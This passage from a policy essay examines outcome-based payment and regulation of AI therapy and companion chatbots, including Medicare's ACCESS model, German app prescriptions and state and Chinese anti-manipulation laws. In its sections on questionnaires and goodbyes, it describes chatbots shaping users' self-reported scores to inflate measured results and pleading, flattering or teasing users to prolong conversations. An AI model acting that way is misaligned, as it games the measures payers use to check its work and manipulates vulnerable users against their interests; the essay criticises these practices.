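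On that reading, each success between the 250th and the 500th is worth $288, more than the company can earn from any one patient in a year. Successes outside that range earn nothing extra. A company just below the target therefore has a strong reason to concentrate on patients who are a point or two short of success, while one far below it has no financial reason to improve a little. CMS plans to publish each organisation's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were, which gives companies that have met the target some reason to keep improving.

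The target allows a company to accept some difficult patients without losing payment. A company with 600 successes among 1,000 patients could take on another 200, fail with all of them and still be paid in full. It also can't easily drop patients who are doing badly. According to HFMA, it may end a patient's enrolment only in a few situations, such as when the patient moves away or the company loses touch with them despite real efforts.

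Losing touch with patients can cost a company money, because a larger share of those who remain must succeed. If 300 of the 1,000 patients stop answering, 500 of the remaining 700, or 71%, must succeed. A typical mental health app loses nearly all its users within a month, so companies in ACCESS will need to be much better at keeping patients.

The scheme therefore still gives the company a reason to keep patients enrolled, but not to encourage extra messages, which bring in no money and cost a little. The company needs patients to fill in questionnaires every quarter, including the last one, and it can't submit final scores until about six months after a patient starts. A patient who recovers in eight weeks, deletes the app and ignores the reminders counts as a failure.

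Once the six months are up, the company has about eight months to submit the final scores, and a later relapse doesn't cancel a success. Scores vary from week to week, so a company that asked the questions often could wait for a good week and submit those scores. CMS collects later scores for monitoring, which might expose a company whose patients keep getting worse after being counted as successes.

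A second rule could discourage companies from sending patients elsewhere. Medicare cuts the payment if more than 10% of a company's patients start certain similar services with another provider, including a psychiatric diagnostic evaluation. If 200 of the 1,000 patients did so, Medicare would pay 80/90 of the company's $144,000, a cut of $16,000. The rule stops Medicare from paying twice for the same care, but it gives a chatbot company a financial reason to hesitate before telling a patient to see a psychiatrist. The cut can't exceed 25%. If the company also faces a cut for missing its target, only the larger cut applies, so a company that missed by a wide margin may lose nothing more.

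### Which AI companies have joined

CMS (2026) published a list of accepted applicants in April. Those in the depression and anxiety track include Slingshot AI, which makes the therapy chatbot Ash, and April Health by Wysa, whose chatbot dates from before today's language models. The track also includes Limbic Care, Jimini Health and Headspace, which all use AI in mental health care, and many organisations that rely on human clinicians. The list doesn't include the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Replika or Character.AI. Accepted companies must still enrol in Medicare and sign an agreement before they can take part.

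O'Reilly's *CMS ACCESS Model launches in July* put the number of organisations involved at nearly 200, while Payerchin's (2026) *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* reported in September that CMS had accepted 160 for the launch. CMS will add tracks for substance use disorders and for quitting tobacco in spring 2027, according to Vaidya's (2026) *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*.

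Nobody knows yet whether patients are doing better. Someone who enrolled on the first day, July 5, 2026, can't have final scores before January 2027.

The price has already drawn complaints. Anh Kremer of Sagent Behavioral Health, a provider in Minnesota, says in *‘The economics just don’t work’* (Becker's Behavioral Health) that she liked the idea until she saw the rates. For $180, Ruth's therapist could offer her one session and a short phone call. Organisations in ACCESS also give up ordinary Medicare billing for the patients they enrol.

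A chatbot company can do much more for that money. At the invented figures used earlier (400 messages a month at half a cent each), a year of conversation costs $24. The remaining $156 has to cover finding patients, following up on questionnaires and paying the clinicians whom Medicare requires. The payment therefore favours companies that use little human time, whether or not patients do as well without it. Robert Longyear, a health policy consultant, expects many organisations to leave the scheme (Rebernik, *Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services to Launch Landmark ACCESS Program*).

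### Paying for recoveries that would have happened anyway

Depression often improves without treatment. Robert Trestman, who chairs a council of the American Psychiatric Association, told Rebernik that this would make it hard to know whether patients had benefited from ACCESS. In the Therabot trial, depressed people on the waiting list improved by an average of 4.2 points on the PHQ-9 in eight weeks, almost the five points that Medicare asks for after a year. Patients in ACCESS also choose to enrol, so they may be more comfortable with apps and more active in looking after their health than other people.

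To address this, CMS may randomly choose a small share of the people who try to enrol and assign them to a control group, according to its *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*. Rebernik puts the share at about 10% in the first year.

The control group can help CMS judge the whole scheme, but it is too small to set most companies' pay. Suppose 55% of a company's 1,000 patients succeed, compared with 45% of 100 people in its control group. The company receives full payment, but the difference of ten percentage points has a margin of error of about ten points, so the company may have done a lot of good or hardly any.

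If the difference is real, the company has produced 100 extra successes for $180,000, or $1,800 each, which is the price of 12 sessions with Ruth's therapist and could be good value. The bill would be the same if the chatbot had made no difference.

### Germany's apps on prescription

Germany deals with this problem by requiring evidence of benefit. Since 2020, doctors and psychotherapists have been able to prescribe approved health apps, including several for depression, anxiety and insomnia, and the public insurers pay for them. For an app to stay on the approved list permanently, its manufacturer must show that it improves patients' health or care, usually with a controlled trial. The app can be listed provisionally while the manufacturer gathers the evidence.

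The patient receives a code that unlocks the app, typically for 90 days. The insurer pays the same price whether she finishes the course or quits on the second day, so the payment works like a case rate. The manufacturer earns more only if someone prescribes another 90 days.

Under the Digital Act, which took effect in March 2024, price agreements between app manufacturers and insurers must make at least 20% of the price depend on performance from January 2026. If an app cost €200, that would be at least €40. In Medicare's scheme, 40% of the full price depends on performance.

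The law lists three things to measure while patients use an app: how long and how often they use it, how satisfied they are with it, and how they rate their own health. It leaves manufacturers and insurers to negotiate how the results affect the price.

Only the last of these measures is about recovery. A patient who sleeps well again after three weeks and stops opening the app would lower the usage figures. If those figures count for much, a rule meant to reward results would partly reward engagement, as Maine's second contract did when it paid addiction clinics for keeping clients 90 days. Including some measure of use could be justified, because an app can't help someone who never opens it. Measuring whether patients completed the planned course would account for this without rewarding further use.

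Satisfaction ratings have the same weakness as a thumbs up after a chat. But the German scheme relies less on these measures than Medicare does on its questionnaires, because the trial has to show that the app works and the later measurements only adjust the price.

### Paying per resolved conversation

Customer service has gone further than healthcare in paying chatbot companies by results. Intercom, a software company, began selling its chatbot Fin in 2023 for $0.99 per resolved conversation. Businesses pay nothing when Fin has to pass a conversation to staff because the customer still needs help.

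Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. So a conversation also counts as resolved when the customer gives up in frustration without asking for more help.

Suppose 1,000 customers talk to Fin. Of these, 300 confirm that it helped, 250 leave without saying whether it did, and 450 ask for a person. Intercom would charge for 550 resolutions, or $544.50. If half of the 250 had given up, the business would have paid about $124 for unresolved conversations, almost a quarter of the bill.

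Sierra, which builds chatbots for large companies, agrees with each client on which outcomes it will charge for. Its examples include resolved support requests, extra sales and "saved cancellations", meaning customers who wanted to leave but changed their minds. When a client pays for saved cancellations, Sierra earns money only if customers stay. Outcome-based payment therefore weakens the incentive to keep customers only if the client wants a different outcome.

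Other sellers charge on a different basis. Zendesk, which began to charge for automated resolutions in 2024, uses a language model to assess whether the customer's problem was solved. That should keep some of the customers who gave up from being counted as resolved, but the model is controlled by Zendesk, which bills for each resolution. Salesforce began in 2024 by charging $2 per conversation, whether or not the problem was solved. In 2025 it added a price of ten cents per action, such as updating a customer's record, which is a form of fee-for-service.

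These definitions are imperfect, but a business can check them cheaply by seeing whether the customer wrote again the next day, asked for a refund or left a bad review. It handles thousands of similar requests and can compare two chatbots on the same ones. Most of the problems are also small and have a clear answer, such as whether a parcel has arrived.

In Ruth's midnight conversations, by contrast, the company learns very little when she stops writing. She may have fallen asleep, or she may have given up on being understood. A companion app that earns money from minutes of use loses income when she leaves. If it were paid under Intercom's definition instead, it would earn money when she left, even if she left because it had bored or upset her.

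### Who would pay for a companion's results?

Most companion apps and general assistants are either free or paid for by their users. A company could promise users their money back if they felt no better after three months, but users would then have a reason to say they felt no better. The coach who charges only for lasting results accepts that risk with a few dozen clients, but a company with millions of users could hardly do so.

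Checking results independently costs too much compared with what a chatbot company earns per user. In Garner's trial with teenagers, verifying that one patient had received the full treatment took $44 of staff time. Character.AI earned an average of 44 cents a month from each user, so a $44 check would use up 100 months of revenue from that user. An automatic questionnaire costs almost nothing but is easier to influence.

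The company and its buyer would also have to agree on which result to pay for. Someone who uses a general assistant for recipes, spreadsheets and worries about her divorce has no single condition to measure for improvement. The maker of a companion app could be paid for lowering users' loneliness scores, but some users aren't lonely and only want an entertaining character to talk to. It would make no sense to pay the company less because those users were still talking to the character a year later.

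Paying for results is easier when the product is narrower. A company with a general assistant could offer a ten-week insomnia course at a separate price and score users' insomnia at the start and end. It would still have its usual incentive to keep people subscribed to the rest of the service, and it could still profit if a user finished the course and kept using the assistant.

### When the chatbot also asks the questions

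A therapist can influence how a client fills in a questionnaire, and so can a chatbot that is present when the user answers. The chatbot could ask the questions right after a pleasant conversation, while the user still feels the brief relief that such conversations often bring. The PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, but a person's mood while answering can affect how she remembers them.

What a chatbot says before asking the questions could also change the answers. It might remark on how far Ruth has come just before asking how often she has felt hopeless. At the start of treatment, it might encourage her to dwell on her worst days, which would leave more room for improvement. Someone attached to the chatbot may also not want to disappoint it with a bad score.

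This can happen without anyone at the company planning it. Suppose the company trains the chatbot to favor the kinds of conversations that precede a large fall in scores. Some of those conversations will have helped people, and others will only have led them to describe themselves more cheerfully. The training rewards both equally, just as training on conversation length rewards the chatbot for dropping a hint after the user says goodbye.

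Buyers can make this harder by sending the questionnaire themselves, at a time the chatbot company doesn't know in advance. They could also test for the problem by having a randomly chosen half of the users answer inside the chat and the other half on the buyer's own page. If the scores were better inside the chat, the buyer would know roughly how much of the improvement to ignore. The test wouldn't catch a chatbot that had taught people over several months to describe their feelings more favourably. Records of sick leave or hospital visits would be harder to influence, but they reveal little about people who are anxious and still go to work.

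### What measurement costs in privacy

A payer who rewards results has to know who used the chatbot and how they felt before and after. In ACCESS, companies send patients' scores to CMS at the start, every quarter and at the end. One of the nine questions on the PHQ-9 is about thoughts of death or self-harm. Trestman warned that the small start-ups in the scheme may not be able to protect such records from hackers.

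Companies in ACCESS must at least follow the federal health privacy law, which generally doesn't cover companion apps. Many people use those apps under a made-up name and may say things there because nobody knows who they are. Paying for results would require the company to track the same person for months, and perhaps to link that person's account to medical or employment records.

A company could avoid questionnaires by having a model estimate users' moods from their conversations. This would save users time, but the company would have to analyse every private chat for signs of illness, and it would be judging its own results. The records could also pass to a buyer whom the users never chose, since private chats were among the assets that Character.AI put up for sale after filing for bankruptcy in October 2026.

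The company could report only totals, such as 550 successes among 1,000 users. This protects users' privacy, but the payer can't check the figures. An independent auditor could inspect the records of a few randomly chosen users. Only those users' records would leave the company, and they would need to agree.

### Employers, insurers and public health services

Employers already buy mental health apps for their staff, and they gain if people take less sick leave. But an employee may not want her employer to know that she is depressed, and in a firm where only a dozen people use the app, even combined results could reveal someone's condition. Employers also care about work, which isn't quite the same as wellbeing, so an employer might see a failure if an employee recovers and decides to leave her job.

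Insurers can observe more, including which members fill prescriptions, see a psychiatrist or go to hospital, and they have enough members to form comparison groups. Private insurers covering 165 million Americans have pledged to adopt payment methods in line with ACCESS, according to Payerchin. They include Cigna, CVS Health, Humana and UnitedHealthcare, according to Fierce Healthcare. But an insurer also saves money when people go without care they need, so a contract that rewards lower spending could pay a chatbot company for keeping patients away from doctors. Americans also change insurers often, which reduces the value of a ten-year recovery to the insurer that paid for it.

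Public health services are probably the best placed of the three to pay for results. They often cover people for life, so they gain from lasting recoveries, and they can afford a proper trial before they buy. England's talking therapy services already collect both questionnaires routinely. A service with a waiting list could give randomly chosen patients a chatbot straight away, compare their results with those of people still waiting, and pay the company according to the difference.

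Such a contract would cover people who seek treatment for a known condition. Most people who discuss their troubles with a chatbot aren't patients, and no employer, insurer or health service pays on their behalf.

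## Which rules and design choices could weaken the incentive to prolong use?

American chatbot laws now in force mainly require services to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to respond when someone mentions suicide. China's rules also require a companion service to stop when the user asks to leave. From January 2027, several American states will restrict emotional pressure by chatbots, but mainly to protect minors.

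| What the measure changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| The company's income | Renewals that need the customer's consent, limits on advertising |
| The company's conduct | Break reminders, no pleas at goodbye, a duty of loyalty |
| What users and regulators can see | Published figures on use and results, internal records that come out in court |

A company subject to a rule on conduct still has a financial reason to prolong use, so someone has to check that it obeys. A rule that changes the company's income needs less checking but can shift the incentive in unexpected ways.

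### Renewals that need a yes

One such rule took effect in Connecticut on October 1, 2026. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), known as SB 5, a company that sells AI by subscription may not renew a subscription or charge for the renewal unless it has sent the customer written notice of the key terms and the customer has accepted them in writing.

Read literally, this means that a companion app can't charge Ruth for another year if she never answers the notice. That could cost companies a lot, since part of their revenue comes from customers who forget to cancel. But the legislators seem to have been more concerned with telling customers about limits on the service. The notice has to describe limits on use and the company's freedom to reduce the service, and a renewal notice need only cover what has changed. Companies will probably argue that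 accepting the terms once also covers later renewals. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the rule, so Ruth couldn't sue over a charge she had forgotten.

If a strict consent rule led idle subscribers to stop paying, a company that now leaves them alone would have more reason to bring them back before the renewal date, perhaps with a message written as if a chatbot character missed them. The rule would therefore work better alongside limits on such messages.

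### What the American laws in force require

New York's law on AI companions has applied since November 5, 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues, though companies need not repeat the opening notice more than once a day. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. A company could comply with both sections even if its chatbot pleaded with users to stay whenever they said goodbye.

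California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026, and was the first comprehensive state law on companion chatbots for minors, according to *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026). The law contains one duty about length of use (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). A company that knows a user is a minor must remind that user to take a break at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The other duties concern disclosure, suicide and sexual content.

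An early draft would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final text does not include this requirement.

| Law | In force from | Duties about leaving or length of use | Duties about disclosure or crises |
|---|---|---|---|
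| New York | November 5, 2025 | None | Notice that the chatbot isn't human, suicide procedure |
| California, SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Break reminder every three hours, for known minors | Notice if users could be misled, suicide procedure |
| China | July 15, 2026 | Prompt stop on request, reminder every two hours, no addiction as a goal | Notice that the service is AI, intervention in emergencies |
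| Connecticut, SB 5 | January 1, 2027 | For minors, no manipulative techniques to extend use, and tools to manage screen time | Notice if users could be misled, suicide and violence procedure |

Few people will see a three-hour reminder. Character.AI's users averaged about two hours a day, much of it presumably in separate visits, and Ruth could talk to a companion for forty minutes every night for years without triggering one. The notices that a chatbot isn't human probably do even less to shorten use. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas that nearly all users know they are talking to a chatbot, and that knowing this doesn't change how they respond emotionally.

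In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, about 190 years of revenue from the average Character.AI user. If the same penalty applied to a rule about goodbyes, it would easily outweigh what a company gains from a slightly longer chat.

### State rules against manipulation

Connecticut will have such a rule for users under 18 from January 1, 2027. SB 5 requires companies to take measures, at least as good as the industry's standards, to prevent a companion chatbot from extending a conversation through manipulative techniques. These include:

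- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete the account
- discouraging the user from taking a break, or suggesting frequent return visits
- reminding the user to come to the chatbot for emotional support
- praising the user excessively
- asking for a gift or purchase by indicating that the relationship depends on it

The list would cover a chatbot that says it exists only for the user. It is less clear whether the list would cover a hint that there is one more thing to say, which kept people longest in the experiment on goodbyes. The hint expresses no distress, and a company could deny that it discourages anyone from taking a break.

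The statute also covers only techniques "intended to extend interaction", but training can produce pleas to stay that nobody intended. Another clause partly addresses this by requiring companies to take measures against optimising engagement in ways that disregard the rest of the list. A company that trained its chatbot to lengthen conversations and never checked how it handled goodbyes would have trouble defending itself under that clause. These protections don't extend to adults such as Ruth, for whom the law's companion rules cover only crises and honesty about the chatbot being a machine.

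Washington and Oregon also restrict manipulative engagement, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Both laws take effect on the same day as Connecticut's, according to WashU Law. Washington's rule for minors covers in-app purchases presented as necessary to maintain the relationship with the chatbot, as IAPP's *A view from DC* explains. Individuals can sue companies in both states, according to FPF's *The Rest of the West*, whereas Connecticut leaves enforcement of its companion rules to the attorney general.

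California has since gone beyond reminders with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), the law will impose time limits on minors' use of chatbots and require companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies must find out every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). A company that doesn't check ages may therefore have to limit adults' use too.

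### China and the European Union

China's rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, customer service and question-answering tools that don't offer it. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation, sets out four articles that bear directly on prolonged use:

- Article 8 forbids pleasing users so excessively that they become dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer.
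- Article 10 forbids companies to make addiction, dependence or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service.
- Article 18 requires a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use.
- Article 19 requires an easy way out. When a user asks to leave, by keyword for example, the service must stop promptly and must not get in the way by continuing the exchange.

The English summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the two-hour reminder as required for users who show signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's translation the requirement applies to every user.

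Article 19 is simpler to apply than Connecticut's list because a company breaks the rule whenever a user asks to leave and its chatbot keeps going, whether the chatbot uses guilt, curiosity or a friendly question. The rules probably don't apply to services outside mainland China, according to Latham & Watkins. If so, MiniMax would have to let users of Xingye leave, but not users of Talkie, the version it offers abroad. In the audit of goodbyes, Talkie often pressed users to stay.

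The fines are small. Serious cases carry fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health is harmed. Talkie and Xingye together earned that much about every ten hours in 2025. Regulators can also suspend new registrations or order a company to stop the service, which is a much greater threat.

The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but it has no rule on how chatbots respond when users say goodbye or on how long people use them. The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address addictive design, manipulative interfaces and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so companies are unlikely to face new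 duties under the act for some years.

### Lawsuits about engagement

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also allege that OpenAI worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency, and they cite flattery and imitated emotion in some of its models as evidence.

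Florida had sued in June over similar concerns. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects that suit to be a model for other plaintiffs and to show legislators what they might prohibit.

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that the company designed its products to entice children in a way that put engagement before their wellbeing (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). In October, the state released an unredacted version of the complaint with examples of harmful chats, but it isn't clear how those chats came about. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy the same month, which makes it less likely that a court will rule on how the company designed its app.

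These are allegations, and none of the cases has yet led to a finding that a company unlawfully prolonged use. Character.AI and Google settled the best-known family lawsuit, over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, in January 2026, but the settlement doesn't establish what happened or why.

In January 2025, advocacy groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether Replika's marketing and design deceived users and encouraged emotional dependence. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million the same year, but for processing personal data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages, not for encouraging dependence.

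The states would need to show more than flattery to prove the allegation about engagement, because training ChatGPT on users' approval can make it flatter people even if OpenAI had no plan to prolong use. The best evidence would be a record of OpenAI comparing two versions and choosing the more flattering one because people came back more often. Plaintiffs can demand such records in court, which outsiders can't do, so even a suit that the states lose could reveal a good deal about how chatbot companies make these choices.

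### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars want the law to impose a general duty on companies instead of banning specific tricks. The law already requires doctors and lawyers to put their clients' interests before their own, because clients know less and have to trust them. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin argued that online companies that collect personal information and invite trust should owe their users similar duties. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed barring companies from designing products or using data in ways that conflict with the interests of the people who trust them.

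This argument applies better to emotional support from a chatbot than to most online services. Ruth confides in the chatbot, can't judge how much of its support she needs, and doesn't know what behavior the company rewarded when training it.

The company that runs the app should owe the duty of loyalty, because it decides how to instruct the chatbot, what to test and how to charge. A firm that only supplies the underlying model often can't see how another company uses it. Connecticut's companion rules already exempt suppliers to the extent that they don't solely decide how the model is used. It is harder to decide when the duty should cover a general assistant. OpenAI doesn't need a special duty to Ruth when she asks it to convert a recipe from ounces to grams, but it may need one when she writes at midnight that she can't face the week. The duty could apply whenever a company advertises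 emotional support or knows from its own data that many people use the product for it.

A court could rarely decide that Ruth's fortieth conversation was one too many, but it could more easily judge what the company knew and chose. Suppose a company tests two versions of its chatbot. People spend 40 minutes a day with one and 25 with the other, and the next day 70% of each group say the time was well spent. If the company picks the 40-minute version and can give no reason except more use, it has put its own interest first. The law would have to require companies to keep such test results, or those wary of liability would stop asking users the next day whether their time was well spent.

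A loyalty law could ban certain conflicts of interest outright, as lawyers' rules do. A lawyer generally may not represent both sides of a dispute, even if neither client would be harmed. The law could ban paying staff a bonus for increasing the time users spend, or training a companion chatbot to maximise the number of messages. This approach would be even simpler because an inspector could check for both practices without measuring users' loneliness.

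*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by Lina Khan and David Pozen, raises a serious objection to giving companies a duty to users. Company directors already owe a duty to shareholders, who gain from the conduct that a duty to users would forbid. A statute can give users priority, but managers will still feel pressure to make money. Similarly, obstetricians owe their patients loyalty, yet many performed more caesareans where the operation paid more.

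Professional duties also rely on personal consequences, such as the loss of a therapist's licence. An engineer whose update makes a chatbot clingier has no licence to lose, and the company would treat a modest fine as a business expense. A law could require a named executive to sign a yearly statement of what the company optimises for, and make that person liable if it is false. China has taken a small step in this direction by letting regulators summon a company's legal representative or most senior manager when a service poses significant risks.

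A duty of loyalty would in one respect be easier to enforce against a company than against a therapist, because a regulator can read the company's test results and audit its chatbot's replies. But the duty has to be specific. Danish doctors responded most to higher fees where professional norms were weakest, and product managers would not know what a bare instruction to be loyal required of them.

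### Stopping points, limits and goodbyes

A therapy session ends after 50 minutes even if the client has more to say. Chatbot conversations have no set end, but designers could add stopping points. Once a user has decided what to write to a lawyer, the chatbot could summarize the decision without asking another question. A ten-week insomnia course could end with a final session and turn off its reminders. The stopping point should depend on what the user came for, because a fixed timer would interrupt some people in the middle of something important and have no effect on the many who use an app briefly every day.

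Users could also set their own limits. The app would ask Ruth at a calm moment how often she wants to use it, and she might choose three evenings a week. On the fourth evening, the chatbot would remind her of that choice. She could change the limit, but the change would take effect the next day, so she couldn't raise it on the spot at midnight when she can't sleep. Many people would never set a limit unless the app asked them at sign-up.

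Limits on use can save a company money if users' messages are expensive to answer, but they reduce its profit if heavy use brings in enough revenue from renewals or advertising. Companies are therefore most likely to adopt limits voluntarily when they have little incentive to prolong use, which is also when their users need the limits least.

Every company should lose little by giving up appeals at goodbye, since they add so little time, and Flourish already does without them. A standard could require that a reply to a goodbye contain no question, no teaser and no sign of hurt. Anyone could test whether an app meets it, and if the app passes 200 trials in a row, its true rate of appeals is very probably below 1.5%.

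The standard needs an exception for emergencies. "Goodbye" can be a sign that someone is thinking of suicide, and a chatbot that just said good night would be following the standard when the person needed help. China's rules require both stopping promptly on request and intervening when a user's life is in danger, so companies there have to tell the two situations apart.

### Publishing who stays and who gets better

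From July 2027, California will require companies to report every year on crisis referrals and how they handle users' suicidal thoughts, but the statute doesn't allow the reports to include anything else. The safety assessments that Chinese companies send to regulators must cover the number of users, their ages and how long they spend on the service, but the rules don't require companies to publish the results.

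The closest precedent for publishing usage figures is a social media rule. From 2028, platforms covered by Connecticut's law must publish yearly figures that include the average time covered users spend on them each day, according to FPF's *SB 5 in Five*.

Time spent on an app and retention are hard to interpret without data on how users fare. These invented figures follow 100 subscribers of two companion apps over six months.

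| After six months | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Still paying and using the app | 35 | 38 |
| Still paying but no longer using it | 25 | 2 |
| Left because they no longer needed it | 5 | 35 |
| Left because of disappointment or cost | 35 | 25 |

App A can advertise 60% retention, compared with 40% for App B, but App B has more active subscribers, fewer disappointed subscribers, and seven times as many people who left because they had finished what they came to do.

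An outside surveyor would have to ask people why they left, because a company could word the question to suit itself. Surveying every user would cost too much, but a sample is enough to publish an average. Interviewing 1,000 randomly chosen users at $44 each, the cost of checking one patient's treatment in Garner's trial, would cost $44,000, which is less than 1% of Character.AI's revenue for one month.

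Published averages could still be unfair, because an app that attracts lonely people will have lonelier users than one that attracts chess players. A company could also improve its figures by discouraging lonely people from using its app. Publishing results from the company's own experiments would avoid most of this problem. For each major update, it could publish the differences in time spent and in wellbeing a month later between users who got the new version and users who kept the old one. Companies already run such comparisons to measure use, so the extra work is mostly the follow-up survey.

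### Choice, free speech and people with no one else

It is hard to see why a legislature should stop an adult who wants to talk to a companion chatbot for three hours every night when it lets her watch television for as long. This is a serious objection to compulsory time limits for adults. It is a much weaker objection to rules requiring chatbots to let users end a conversation, since a chatbot that stops when asked is doing what the user chose. Limits that a user sets herself also add to her choices, as long as she can remove them.

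Free speech is a greater legal obstacle in the United States. FPF notes that courts have blocked two social media laws, a Virginia time limit for minors and a Colorado requirement for health warnings. Chatbot companies could bring similar challenges, but courts still haven't settled whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in the Setzer case declined to hold at that early stage that they do, and the case settled without resolving the question.

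Rules about billing and exit are probably the least vulnerable to legal challenge, because they govern a transaction and apply whatever the chatbot says. Connecticut's rule against excessive praise is more vulnerable, since a court would have to decide how much praise is too much. Requiring a company to state facts about its own product may be easier to defend in court than requiring it to warn users of a disputed harm.

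The most troubling objection to strict rules is that they could cut off people's access to chatbots. DLA Piper (2026) warns that Connecticut's law may in practice ban chatbots for minors, because it covers so many products and companies can't fully control what a language model writes. Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill for a similar reason. A company that faces heavy penalties for a few bad replies may find it cheaper to turn away everyone under 18, including teenagers who have nobody else to talk to.

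Legislators can reduce this risk by punishing companies for failing to test and correct the chatbot, rather than for every bad reply. SB 5 partly does this by requiring preventive measures instead of perfect results, although nobody yet knows what the "industry standards" for those measures are. OpenAI supported Adam's Law and praised it for keeping useful tools available to young people, so at least one large company expects to keep serving them under strict rules. Smaller companies may find age checks and parental alerts harder to afford.

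For a housebound adult who talks to a companion chatbot every day, losing it suddenly may be worse than using it too much. China requires companies to announce planned service closures in advance. A better rule would also give users time to save their conversations and require the company to help people who depend on the app find other support before it closes.
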